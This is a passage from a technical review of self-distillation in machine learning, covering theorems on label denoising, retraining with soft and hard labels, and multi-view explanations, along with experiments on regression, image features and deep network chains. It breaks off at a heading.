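They assume normally distributed features mainly for convenience, and say that weaker conditions on the features' moments are often enough. The general theorem also allows the features' variances to change between rounds. The assumption that the true pattern is linear in fixed features is harder to remove, because a neural network learns its features during training. A new round can therefore change the directions as well as the share kept along each one.

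Finally, if every round added fresh noise to its labels, the random error would no longer tend to zero.

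## Theory for classification

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. If a round of self-distillation halves all the scores, the squared error changes but the predictions stay the same. A student can therefore be less confident than its teacher and still more accurate, as long as retraining corrects more errors than it introduces.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the target class. Logistic regression is the simplest model that uses it. For two classes, it computes a weighted sum of the features, z, and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is above one half when z is positive. These probabilities are not linear in the training targets, so the exact formulas for ridge regression do not apply. Most of the results below rely on approximations or very large samples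 instead.

### When only the student recovers the true labels

Das and Sanghavi prove a theorem for two classes of equal size in which a fraction f of each class has the wrong label. Every input has a feature vector of norm 1. The inner product of two inputs' feature vectors is c, between 0 and 1, if the inputs are from the same class, and zero otherwise. The teacher and student are logistic regressions with the same ridge penalty λ, and the student trains only on the teacher's probabilities.

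Suppose the classes are cats and dogs, and one photo of a cat is mislabelled "dog". The teacher's score for this photo is a weighted sum of the photo's similarities to all the training photos, including itself. The photo's similarity to itself is 1, so its own label affects the score more than any other single label does. But the training set contains many other cats, most of them labelled correctly.

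To see which influence is stronger, replace the probability curve with its tangent at a score of zero, as Das and Sanghavi do in their proof, and let the number of examples n grow while nλ stays fixed. The teacher's probability for the true class is then

[1/(1 + r)] × (1 − f) + [r/(1 + r)] × (own label),

where the own label counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and r = (1 − c)/(4nλ). The first part is the average label of the class. A photo's own label counts for more when the photos in a class are less alike or the penalty is weaker.

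The student averages the teacher's probabilities in the same way. The class average is still 1 − f, but the weight on the photo's own label falls from r/(1 + r) to (r/(1 + r))². The next table shows the probability of the true class when r = 0.3 and 40 per cent of the labels are wrong.

| | Given label | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with the wrong label | 0 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Cat with the right label | 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

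The teacher reproduces the wrong label, but the student predicts the right one. The student is less confident about the cats with the right label, but it still classifies them correctly.

The outcome depends on the fraction of wrong labels. For r = 0.3, solving the equations without the tangent approximation gives these ranges for very large samples:

- **Below about 36 per cent:** The teacher already recovers every true label, so there is nothing left for the student to correct.
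- **Between about 36 and 47 per cent:** The student recovers every true label, while the teacher repeats every wrong one.
- **Above about 47 per cent:** Both repeat every wrong label.

The theorem guarantees the student's advantage only between 37.5 and 46.1 per cent, because the proof must allow for approximation errors. The changes at the limits are abrupt because all photos with a wrong label are interchangeable in this model. Some real photos would be easier to correct than others.

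The result is about the training inputs, although Das and Sanghavi state it as accuracy on the whole population. A new cat photo has no training label. Under the same assumptions, the teacher gives it a probability of about 1 − f of being a cat, so it is classified correctly even without retraining. The theorem explains how retraining can correct the training labels. On real data, this can also help with new inputs, because a new input resembles some training inputs more than others, and errors in their labels affect its prediction.

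### Repeated rounds as label averaging

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, extend this analysis to any number of classes and rounds. They also use a linear approximation and assume that similarity depends only on whether two inputs belong to the same class. After round t of pure distillation, the probabilities for a training input are the sum of three parts:

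- h_pointᵗ⁺¹ × its own given label
- (h_classᵗ⁺¹ − h_pointᵗ⁺¹) × the average given label in its true class
- (1 − h_classᵗ⁺¹) × equal probabilities for all classes

Both h's are shrinkage factors, as in kernel regression. The factor h_class applies to the directions that separate whole classes, and h_point applies to the directions along which inputs of the same class differ. Because h_class is larger, the influence of an input's own label shrinks faster than that of the class average. The model is not given the true classes, and it averages within them only because their members have similar features.

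A student recovers every true label if, in each class, the share of right labels exceeds the share of any one wrong label by more than

1 / [(h_class/h_point)ᵗ⁺¹ − 1].

This threshold falls every round. One of their examples has ten classes of 100 inputs each, with similarities of 0.02 within a class and 0.01 between classes. With their penalty, h_class is 0.66 and h_point is 0.49. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the formula gives these limits on the share of wrong labels a student can correct.

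| Round | 0 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share of wrong labels | none | 27% | 50% | 63% | 85% |

In Jeong and Chung's formula, the true class keeps its lead in every later round, though by a shrinking margin, so the top-ranked class never changes back. The formula therefore does not support their conclusion that too many rounds hurt because all the probabilities eventually become equal. A fall in accuracy has to come from something the formula leaves out, such as some classes fading faster than others because their members are less alike.

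They also propose a shortcut that needs only one round. The student's target gives a probability of one half to each of the teacher's two top-ranked classes. For an input with a wrong label, these are normally the wrong class and the true one, so the two become equally likely. The true class then appears in the targets of every member of the class, so it ranks first after averaging. In very large samples, this works whenever the right label is the most common one in each class. In the ten-class example, almost 90 per cent of the labels can then be wrong.

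### Whether denoising or dark knowledge matters more

In these models the features separate the classes perfectly. Takanami and colleagues instead study two overlapping groups of points and measure the error on new inputs. The centres of the groups lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. Every feature has noise of variance Δ, and some of the labels are wrong. The classifier is linear, and the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. They derive the error with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and find that the result agrees well with simulations.

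Their formula lets them search for the best penalties and the best inverse temperature, which controls how close the soft labels are to hard ones. They can then separate denoising from dark knowledge in two ways. With no wrong labels, there is nothing to denoise, so any gain must come from the soft labels, and the best student lowers the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. With wrong labels, hard labels, which carry no dark knowledge, work nearly as well as soft ones wherever the gain is large. Soft labels have a clear relative advantage only with few wrong labels or little data, where the gain is small.

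Denoising is therefore the main cause of improvement in this model. It helps most with a moderate number of examples per feature. With very few, the teacher is too inaccurate to correct the labels, and with very many, it is already so accurate that distillation can add little.

### When to stop

Takanami and colleagues recommend stopping after a few rounds. The reason is clearest for squared loss with a very heavy penalty, where every shrinkage factor s²/(s² + λ) is almost proportional to s², so the weak directions fade as fast as possible relative to the strong ones. After many rounds, only the direction along which the inputs spread most is left, and the given labels determine only which side belongs to which class.

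This direction is useful only when there is enough data. With more than Δ² examples per feature, the gap between the groups makes the inputs spread noticeably more along the line joining the groups' centres, so the direction is close to that line. With fewer examples, chance variation hides the gap, and Takanami and colleagues show that the error approaches 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

The next table gives the errors, in per cent, that we calculate for a large sample and a small one. The large sample has ten examples per feature, a Δ of 0.5 and 40 per cent of its labels wrong. The small sample has one example per feature, a Δ of 1.2 and 30 per cent of its labels wrong. The last column gives the error of a single fit to correct labels.

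| Sample | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Endless rounds | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 17.3 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Small | 37.7 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 35.7 | 50 | 26.9 |

Retraining removes nearly all the damage from wrong labels in the large sample, and extra rounds do no harm. In the small sample, it removes only a fifth of the damage before the error starts to rise. Takanami and colleagues find that stopping at the right round in the small sample gives almost the same error as choosing the best penalty for every round.

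Unequal class sizes cause another problem. The classifier then needs an intercept, a constant added to every score, which the ridge penalty usually doesn't shrink. A heavy penalty shrinks the rest of the score until the intercept dominates. Shrinkage then does change the top-ranked class, and the classifier assigns almost everything to one class. Takanami and colleagues recommend keeping the intercept from the first fit and retraining only the other coefficients, which brings the error close to the lowest possible in their example.

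### Retraining on hard labels

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* proves that a student can improve on its teacher without soft labels. The proof assumes two classes separated by a gap, with a fraction f of the labels flipped at random. The teacher's coefficients are the average of each input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. The student uses the same formula, with the teacher's predicted classes as labels.

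Retraining helps when the teacher's labels are more accurate than the given ones. The given labels are wrong equally often everywhere, but the teacher makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, so it corrects many of the wrong labels far from the boundary. One simulation used 300 examples with 50 features and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. When the gap between the classes was wide, retraining raised test accuracy from 89 to 97.67 per cent. When the gap was somewhat narrower, accuracy was 68 per cent both before and after retraining.

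The theorem guarantees a gain if f is close enough to one half and the number of examples lies in a certain range. For d features, that range runs from roughly d/(1 − 2f)², times a logarithmic factor, to d²/(1 − 2f)². Both limits fall as f moves further below one half. In the proof, the teacher's error cannot fall faster than exponentially in the number of examples, at a rate containing the factor (1 − 2f)², whereas the main term in the bound for the student has a rate containing only 1 − 2f. With 45 per cent of the labels flipped, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1.

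The same paper proposes consensus-based retraining, where the student trains only on the examples for which the teacher's prediction agrees with the given label. This leaves fewer examples, but their labels are more accurate. In the paper's tests with noisy labels, this version worked better than using all the predictions, but the theorem does not cover it.

### The best way to combine predictions and given labels

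*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the targets that give the lowest error in the next round. Like Takanami and colleagues, it uses a linear classifier and two overlapping groups of points. The best target for an example is its expected true label, given the model's current score and the label supplied with the example. If the classes are +1 and −1, this is twice the probability of class +1, minus 1.

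Bayes' rule gives that probability. For classes of equal size, the logarithm of the odds in favour of class +1 is

(given label) × log[(1 − f)/f] + k × score,

where k is a positive number that depends on the accuracy of the current classifier. The given label always contributes the same amount of evidence, while the score contributes more the further it is from zero.

If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, a given label multiplies the odds for its class by 1.5. Suppose the score alone gives odds of 4 to 1 for some class. If the given label agrees, the odds become 6 to 1 and the target is 0.71 towards that class. If it disagrees, the odds fall to about 2.7 to 1 and the target is 0.45. Hard-label retraining uses a target of 1 in both cases, while consensus-based retraining uses 1 in the first and drops the example in the second. Consensus-based retraining is therefore a rough version of the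 best rule, which also gives less weight to examples where the score and the given label disagree.

A fixed mixing weight ξ cannot reproduce this rule, because it treats confident and uncertain predictions alike. But the rule requires f, which people rarely know unless they flip labels on purpose to protect privacy. Such privacy protection is the main application of consensus-based retraining.

The scores on the training inputs also need a correction, since each one partly reflects the example's own earlier target. The same influence makes the teacher repeat wrong labels in Das and Sanghavi's theorem. Javanmard and colleagues subtract it, so that a score on a training input behaves like a score on a new one. Their practical version for fixed image features omits this correction. With 45 per cent of the labels flipped, that version did worse than consensus-based retraining after one round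 but better after ten.

Javanmard and colleagues also prove that retraining improves a poor starting model, and they warn that it can make a good one worse. Their formulas show that this harm cannot occur when the starting model is trained on the given labels. A next round that used only those labels, without the model's scores, would be as accurate as the first fit, so the best combination of labels and scores is at least as accurate. They also prove that if one round improves accuracy, the next cannot reduce it. Retraining can hurt only when the starting model has better information, such as one trained on cleaner labels.

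### Self-distillation as an implicit ensemble

All these models use fixed features, whereas neural networks learn theirs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, argue that two networks with the same design learn different features because they start from different random weights. The student then combines the teacher's features with its own.

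In the "multi-view" data model, each class has two features, such as a car's wheels and headlights, and either one is enough to recognise the class. Most examples show both features clearly, but a small fraction μ show only one clearly, as when a photo taken from the front hides a car's wheels. Examples also contain faint traces of other classes' features, and all labels are correct.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove the following for a two-layer convolutional network, a simple type of image network:

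1. For almost every class, the network learns only one of the two features, and the random starting weights determine which one.
2. This feature is enough to classify most training examples. Once the network classifies them confidently, they have almost no effect on further training.
3. Too few examples remain to teach the network the other feature, so it fits them through their random noise. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent.
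4. On new data, the network gets about half of the single-feature examples wrong, so its error is about μ/2.

An ensemble that averages several networks with different starting weights has almost all the features and very little error. Soft labels can pass these features on to a student. Suppose a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes. A teacher that recognises cats by their eyes gives this car a small probability of "cat", and the student has to learn the eye feature to match that probability.

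In self-distillation there is only one teacher, but the student also learns features from its own starting weights. For a given class, the teacher and student have a one-half chance of learning the same feature. Only then does the student still lack the other feature, which is the only one present in half of the single-feature examples. The expected error is therefore about μ/4, and the theorem proves an upper bound of 0.26μ. In this theorem, the student trains first on the given labels and then on the teacher's predictions, so the proof does not cover a student that never sees the given labels.

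Their experiments used the CIFAR-100 photographs and CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes, without adding wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, one network design had an average accuracy of 76.4 per cent on its own, 78.1 per cent after self-distillation and 81.1 per cent as an ensemble of ten. All six designs gained between 1.5 and 2.2 percentage points from self-distillation on CIFAR-100, although the single networks already had about 100 per cent training accuracy.

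By contrast, self-distillation improved only 3 of 13 results for kernel models, whose features are fixed. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the kernel models, because their baseline was the best of ten single models, while the networks' baseline was the average of ten. But many of the kernel students were several points worse, so the baseline does not explain the whole difference.

Other experiments support the assumption about the data. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of another network. In one case, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1 to 69.2 per cent, while that of the ensemble fell only from 79.6 to 78.2. Many pictures could evidently be recognised from different parts of the input. On artificial data without several features per class, ensembles gave little or no improvement in most cases. These experiments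 test ensembles, so they support the explanation of self-distillation only indirectly.

### Where the explanations predict different results

Training on clean labels is the clearest way to test the two explanations against each other. If self-distillation works by averaging out wrong labels, it should not help when all the labels are right, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li predict that it will halve the error. Each prediction holds for the kind of model it comes from. On fixed image features with uncorrupted labels, Das and Sanghavi's students were slightly worse than their teachers, while Allen-Zhu and Li's fully trained networks improved. Both mechanisms could therefore be real, since denoising could happen in any model, but only models that learn their own features could gain from learning extra ones.

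For denoising, the teacher's hard labels are nearly as good as its soft ones, provided that it has not fitted all the wrong labels. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, however, hard labels should add nothing, because a teacher with 100 per cent training accuracy produces hard labels identical to the given ones.

Another test is to give the teacher and student the same starting weights. In Allen-Zhu and Li's procedure, the two networks would then be identical after training on the given labels, so the student would have nothing to learn from its teacher. Starting weights do not affect the denoising results for logistic and ridge regression, because the penalised loss has only one minimum.

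The explanations also differ on repeated rounds. Allen-Zhu and Li analyse only one round, but if their argument extends to more, every student with new starting weights would add features and the error would keep falling. In the model of Takanami and colleagues, denoising stops reducing the error after a few rounds, and with too little data the error then rises towards that of guessing.

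## Experiments on regression data, fixed image features and deep networks

Students outperform their teachers in many published experiments, but the teacher often had a poorly chosen penalty or much less training than the chain of students received in total. Experiments with ridge regression on real data are closest to the theory, followed by those with linear classifiers on fixed image features, and then those with deep networks, which learn their own features.

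### Regression data

Pareek and colleagues tested one and two rounds of anchored mixing on three public datasets. Air Quality involves predicting the nitrogen dioxide concentration in an Italian city from five gas sensors, the temperature and two measures of humidity. Airfoil contains sound levels from NASA tests of aerofoil sections, and the third dataset covers the energy use of appliances. They fitted every model to 30 per cent of the data, used another 30 per cent to choose the penalty and the mixing weights, and measured the error on the remaining 40 per cent. They tuned the penalty for the baseline, ordinary ridge regression, in the same way.

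The next table gives the results for Air Quality. The unit of error is the variance of the training labels.

| Model | Penalty λ | Mixing weights | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 100 | – | 2.01 |
| One round | 1,000 | −4.1 | 1.99 |
| Two rounds | 1,000 | −0.9 and −16.2 | 1.06 |

One round barely changed the error, while two rounds nearly halved it. Two rounds also gave the lowest error on Airfoil. On the appliance data, neither one nor two rounds improved on ridge regression. The weight chosen for a single round was 0.1, which makes the student almost a copy of its teacher. Pareek and colleagues confirmed that these data do not meet the conditions of their theorem.

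The Air Quality result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. An error of 2.01 is very poor, since always predicting the average label would give an error of 1 on the training data. Pareek and co-workers split the dated records in time order. They trained the models on the months after March 2004, chose the mixing weights using the months that followed, and tested on the last months, up to early 2005. The relation between sensor readings and pollution may have changed by then.

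The two weights in the table imply that the second round amplified the main pattern in the training data, whereas in the theory it removes noise. The squared singular values of the eight standardised features add up to about 16,700, so the largest must lie between 2,080 (the average) and 16,700. With λ = 1,000 and these weights, the student keeps between 107 and 207 per cent of the labels' component along the strongest direction. Removing noise never requires keeping more than 100 per cent. The amplification probably helps because the later months differ from the earlier ones.

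Two rounds have three adjustable numbers to adapt to that change, while ridge regression has one. A fairer baseline would also rescale the ridge model's predictions to fit the middle months, or include those months in its training data.

A student with a very large weight can still behave much like an ordinary ridge model. The best single round on Airfoil had a penalty λ of only 1 and a weight ξ of 66.5. When the teacher shrinks little, a student behaves roughly like a ridge model with penalty λ(1 + ξ), here 67.5. Along a direction of average strength, we calculate that the student keeps 85 per cent of the labels' component, compared with 87 per cent for this ridge model.

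Dang and colleagues also used Air Quality, training on the first 70 per cent of the records and testing on the rest. In their plots, the best single round has a substantially lower error than the best ridge model, whereas Pareek and colleagues gained only 1 per cent from one round. The different split may be part of the reason. Another reason is that Dang and colleagues calculated the mixing weight for these plots from the test data. The plots therefore show the lowest error that any weight could reach, but nobody could have chosen that weight in advance.

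Experiments on four datasets checked the curvature test from "Theory: one round that mixes predictions with the given labels". The test uses the error curve around the best ridge penalty to tell whether some student can beat the best ridge model. The task in BlogFeedback is to predict how many comments a blog post will receive in the next day, and in Communities and Crime it is to predict rates of violent crime. The CIFAR-10 experiments fitted ridge regression to features from a pretrained image network.

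| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Does the test pass? | Does a student beat the best ridge model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogFeedback | 2,619 | 280 | Yes | Yes |
| Air Quality | 5,175 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Communities and Crime | 398 | 99 | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 features | 2,000 | 512 | No | No |

The test was correct in all four cases, but it could have been wrong only in the last two. Passing it proves that there is a gain, even in the average error on a fixed set of test examples, but a gain is still possible when a dataset fails it. On the last two datasets, which failed, a single round of self-distillation could not improve on a well-chosen penalty.

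At badly chosen penalties, the best student improved on its teacher on all of these datasets. The best weight lay between 0 and 1 only for a narrow range of penalties. When Dang and colleagues restricted the weight to between 0 and 1, the student's error mostly matched that of either the teacher or the purely distilled model. They also estimated the weight from the training data alone. The estimated error was closest to the true error on the CIFAR features, where training and test data were most alike, and the estimated weights were correctly negative for over-regularised teachers.

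### Classifiers on fixed image features

Das and Sanghavi started with two image networks, ResNet-34 and VGG-16, already trained on a large collection of photographs called ImageNet. They kept these networks fixed and trained only a new final layer, which amounts to logistic regression with many classes. Their five datasets were CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (everyday objects), Food-101, Stanford Cars and Flowers-102. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones in three ways:

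- **Random corruption:** The wrong label can be any other class.
- **Hierarchical corruption:** The wrong label comes from a group of similar classes, so a trout may become a shark but not a rabbit.
- **Adversarial corruption:** The wrong label is one of the five classes that a teacher trained on correct labels finds hardest to tell apart from the true class.

The next table gives the accuracy on test images, in per cent, for several mixing weights. Each accuracy is an average of three runs. The last column gives the best weight tried, with its accuracy in brackets.

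| Features | Wrong labels | ξ = 0 (teacher) | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 (pure) | ξ = 1.5 | ξ = 2 | Best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | 50% random | 57.6 | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 1.5 (67.7) |
| Caltech-256, VGG-16 | 50% random | 61.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 3.5 (67.0) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 50% hierarchical | 50.8 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 55.3 | 54.3 | 1.2 and 1.5 (55.3) |
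| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 50% hierarchical | 41.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 1.7 (48.8) |
| Food-101, ResNet-34 | 50% adversarial | 48.9 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 1.2 (50.8) |
| Food-101, VGG-16 | 50% adversarial | 37.0 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 40.5 | 1.5 (41.4) |
| Stanford Cars, ResNet-34 | 30% random | 25.0 | 27.2 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 1.2 (28.5) |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-34 | 30% adversarial | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 51.9 | 5 (53.6) |

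The best weight is above 1 in every row. Its advantage over pure distillation is 3.9 percentage points on Caltech-256 with VGG-16 features but practically zero on Food-101 with ResNet-34 features. Choosing the best weight by test accuracy slightly overstates its advantage, but accuracy rises and falls smoothly with ξ in most rows, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

With correct labels, Das and Sanghavi tried only pure distillation, which slightly lowered accuracy. The next table gives the difference in accuracy between the purely distilled student and its teacher, in percentage points, for ResNet-34 features.

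| Dataset and corruption | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, random | −0.04 | +2.51 | +6.14 | +8.54 |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | −0.04 | +2.32 | +5.08 | +5.77 |
| CIFAR-100, random | −0.23 | +0.63 | +1.34 | +2.11 |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchical | −0.23 | +1.19 | +2.80 | +4.19 |
| Food-101, random | −0.37 | +0.10 | +0.47 | +1.12 |
| Food-101, adversarial | −0.37 | +0.25 | +0.77 | +1.85 |

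The gain grows with the share of wrong labels in every row, as the denoising explanation predicts, but the student regains only part of what the teacher loses. When half of the Caltech-256 labels are wrong at random, the teacher loses 26.4 points and the student regains 8.5. On Food-101 with adversarial corruption, the student regains 1.9 of the 14.7 points lost. Their theorem, in which the student can recover every true label, assumes that all members of a class are equally similar to each other, which is not true of real photographs.

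#### Comparison with a stronger penalty

Weight decay is the usual name for a ridge penalty in neural-network training. All of these tests set it to 0.0005, which Das and Sanghavi say was the first value they tried. They repeated some tests with other values, which lets us compare a student with a teacher that had a stronger penalty. The next table gives test accuracies for CIFAR-100 with hierarchical corruption and ResNet-34 features.

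| Wrong labels | Teacher, decay 0.0005 | Pure student, decay 0.0005 | Teacher, decay 0.001 | Pure student, decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.77 | 72.54 | 72.99 | 72.26 |
| 10% | 69.39 | 70.58 | 70.59 | 70.62 |
| 30% | 62.18 | 64.98 | 64.64 | 66.41 |
| 50% | 50.80 | 54.99 | 54.71 | 58.53 |

The second and third columns of accuracies differ by at most half a point in every row, so doubling the teacher's penalty gives nearly the same accuracy as one round of distillation, with one training run instead of two. The approximation λ(1 + ξ) from ridge regression suggests this, because it equals 2λ when ξ = 1. For example, where a ridge teacher keeps 90 per cent of a component, a purely distilled student keeps 81 per cent and a teacher with twice the penalty keeps 82 per cent.

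With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, the stronger penalty also cuts the student's advantage from 1.19 points to 0.03. With 50 per cent wrong, the advantage is about 4 points at both penalties, so even the stronger one was probably too weak. Das and Sanghavi did not search for the best weight decay, so it is unclear whether a student could beat a well-tuned teacher on these features.

The penalty mattered even more on Caltech-256 with half of the labels randomly corrupted. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised the teacher's accuracy from 39.8 to 57.6 per cent. The best student at the lower weight decay reached only 52.9 per cent.

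With correct labels too, pure distillation did worse when the teacher had a stronger penalty. On Caltech-256, it gained 0.25 points with a weight decay of 0.0001 and lost 0.04 with 0.0005. On CIFAR-100, it lost 0.23 points with 0.0005 and 0.73 with 0.001.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) cites Das and Sanghavi's work as showing that a purely distilled student can tolerate more label noise than its teacher. This is correct when both have the same penalty, but in the CIFAR-100 tests the teacher could gain nearly the same tolerance from a stronger penalty.

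Unequal training time is not a serious concern in these experiments, because more training would hardly have changed the teacher. With fixed features, the penalised loss has only one minimum, and Das and Sanghavi chose the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss.

### Chains of deep networks

The best-known results for several rounds come from Furlanello and colleagues, who trained DenseNet image networks on CIFAR-100. Pareek and colleagues quote their test errors for single networks as 18.25 per cent for the teacher and 17.61, 17.22 and 16.59 per cent after one, two and three rounds. Furlanello and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several students, which lowered the error further, but averaging networks improves accuracy even without distillation. Current image models are far more accurate than any of these, so only the differences between these errors matter here.

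CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so the three rounds removed 64, 39 and 63 mistakes. If two equally good networks disagreed on 1,000 images, with exactly one of them right each time, the difference between their numbers of mistakes would have a standard deviation of about 32. One round's gain is therefore only one or two standard deviations, and the random starting weights add further variation. The total gain of 166 mistakes is much harder to attribute to chance. Pareek and colleagues also mention that Yang and co-workers reproduced these experiments.

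Producing the third student takes four full training runs, while the teacher takes one. Testing whether the teacher's predictions themselves help would require training an ordinary network for the same total time, with its learning rate and weight decay tuned for that duration.

Three rounds are too few to tell whether accuracy eventually falls. Mobahi and colleagues ran chains of more than ten rounds of pure distillation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and believe they were the first to observe the decline. They repeated each chain ten times with new random starting weights. Most tests used a ResNet-50 network and squared error on the class probabilities. Test accuracy rose at first and then fell, while accuracy on the given training labels went down. They found similar curves with cross-entropy, and with VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

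The theory predicts both the rise and fall in test accuracy and the fall in training accuracy, but imperfect copying could produce the same curves. If each student stops training before it matches its teacher, errors build up from round to round, and accuracy on the given labels falls regardless of which patterns are lost. Mobahi and co-workers plotted which patterns faded in their sine-curve example, but for networks they reported only accuracy and loss, which can't distinguish selective shrinkage from a general build-up of errors.

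One observation by Mobahi and co-workers conflicts with the theory. In kernel regression, the training error on the given labels rises every round, whereas in the networks the training loss on those labels fell at first and rose later. They take this as a sign that self-distillation works differently from early stopping, but their kernel model cannot produce this pattern either.

The early gain may have arisen partly because the first network had not finished learning. On CIFAR-10, each network trained for 64,000 steps with 16 images per step, or about 20 passes through the data. If the teacher's soft predictions are easier to fit than the given labels, a student could learn more in the same number of steps, and a teacher trained for 40 passes might have matched the first student. But the CIFAR-100 networks trained for about 82 passes and their loss followed a similar trend, so short training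 may not be the whole explanation.

The networks also used only slight weight decay, and Mobahi and co-workers say they wanted a simple set-up rather than the highest accuracy. In the theory, a round of distillation helps most when the teacher has little regularisation. The experiments therefore support the claim that accuracy can rise and then fall, but they do not show that it would rise at all with a well-tuned teacher.

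#### Hard labels and new inputs

Mobahi and colleagues repeated the self-distillation chains with hard labels and were surprised to find that accuracy improved again. Their networks fitted nearly all of the training labels, so the teacher changed only a small fraction of them. Under Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, hard labels from such a teacher should add almost nothing. New starting weights alone shouldn't raise the average of ten runs either.

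The few changed labels may therefore have a disproportionate effect. The examples that a network fails to fit often have wrong or ambiguous labels, and replacing those labels would be a form of denoising. Mobahi and co-workers also suspect a connection with learning from noisy labels, but leave it for future work.

These chains all reuse the original training images. Wu and colleagues study chains in which every round labels new inputs. In the first version of their work, they tested the theory on synthetic data. In the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they add experiments with neural networks and report the same pattern, in which early rounds remove noise and later rounds lose signal.

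In their linear model, one can calculate the remaining noise and the lost signal separately. A network's U-shaped error curve does not separate them, and Mobahi and co-workers found that accuracy rose and then fell even without new inputs. A more direct test would run two chains on the same images, one starting from correct labels and the other from partly wrong ones. If the early gain comes from removing label noise, it should mostly disappear in the chain that starts from correct labels, while the later decline should remain in both.

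In their newer work on regression, Pareek and colleagues also leave larger tests of repeated distillation with free mixing weights for future research. Their method needs many training runs to choose the weights. These runs take less than a minute for their regression problems but could take weeks for large networks.

### Networks that stop early

Mobahi and colleagues also tested whether early stopping could replace self-distillation. After every round of self-distillation, they recorded the training loss on the original CIFAR-10 labels. They then trained new ResNet-50 networks on those labels and stopped each one when it reached one of the recorded losses. If both methods regularised in the same way, networks with equal training loss should have had similar test accuracy, but their accuracies differed with both squared error and cross-entropy.

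The experiment supports the claim that self-distillation and early stopping have different effects, but it doesn't show which is better, because the best stopping point may not be at any of the recorded losses. A fair comparison would choose the stopping point and the number of rounds separately on validation data, then compare the two resulting networks. It would also need to consider training time, since the round 5 student takes six full runs, while an early-stopped network takes at most one if it reaches the target loss within the usual number of steps.

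The experiment also stops gradient descent early, whereas the paper's theory models early stopping as a larger ridge penalty. Early stopping and a larger penalty can behave quite differently (see "Theory: retraining only on the model's own predictions"), so the theory does not predict which networks should do better.

### Other explanations for the gains in deep networks

#### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target probability for the labelled class is 1. Label smoothing lowers this target, for example to 0.9, and spreads the rest equally over all classes. It discourages overconfident predictions and often improves accuracy. Soft pseudo-labels also have probabilities below 1, so self-distillation might work for the same reason.

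Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, argue that self-distillation only partly resembles label smoothing. According to Pareek and colleagues' summary, Zhang and Sabuncu measured the uncertainty of predictions in chains of several rounds and concluded that soft labels capture how uncertain each example is. Label smoothing lowers the target equally for every image, whereas a teacher model can assign a higher probability to its label for a clear photograph than for a blurred one. Zhang and Sabuncu associate part of the gain with this variation in confidence.

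If every label is correct, Jeong and Chung's formula from "Theory for classification" reduces to label smoothing, because an example's own label is then the same as the average label in its class. After round t, a share 1 − h_classᵗ⁺¹ is spread equally over the classes. In their ten-class example, this share is 34 per cent for the teacher and 56 per cent for the first student. Their model treats all members of a class as equally typical, so they all get the same confidence.

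When a label is wrong, a smoothed target still ranks it first, while the class average can rank the true class first. Label smoothing could therefore account for some of the gain on clean data, but it cannot correct wrong labels as a teacher's targets can.

More variation in confidence is not always better. Das and Sanghavi measured how widely the predicted probability of the true class ranged across the test images of each class. The range was smaller for the student than for the teacher, but the student was more accurate. When many labels are wrong, much of the variation in the teacher's confidence is error. Variation should help only when it reflects real differences between the images. Comparing self-distillation with well-tuned label smoothing on clean data would test how much that variation adds.

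#### Imperfect copying

Fidelity is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that fidelity is often surprisingly low, even when the student is large enough to match the teacher perfectly. They identified optimisation difficulties as a main reason, and also found that students with higher fidelity do not always generalise better.

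This is a problem for the view that a student improves by absorbing everything its teacher has learned, but it is less puzzling for self-distillation, because a perfect copy would have exactly the teacher's accuracy. Any gain has to come from differences between the student's predictions and the teacher's. In ridge regression, the penalty creates those differences predictably. In a deep network, they may also depend on the optimiser, the length of training and the random starting weights.

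Low fidelity is therefore compatible with regularisation, but it makes the theory harder to apply. The kernel results assume that every round finds the exact minimum of its objective. When a network stops short of that minimum, changing the learning rate could alter the effect of a round even with the same data, architecture and weight decay.

#### Exaggerated training bias

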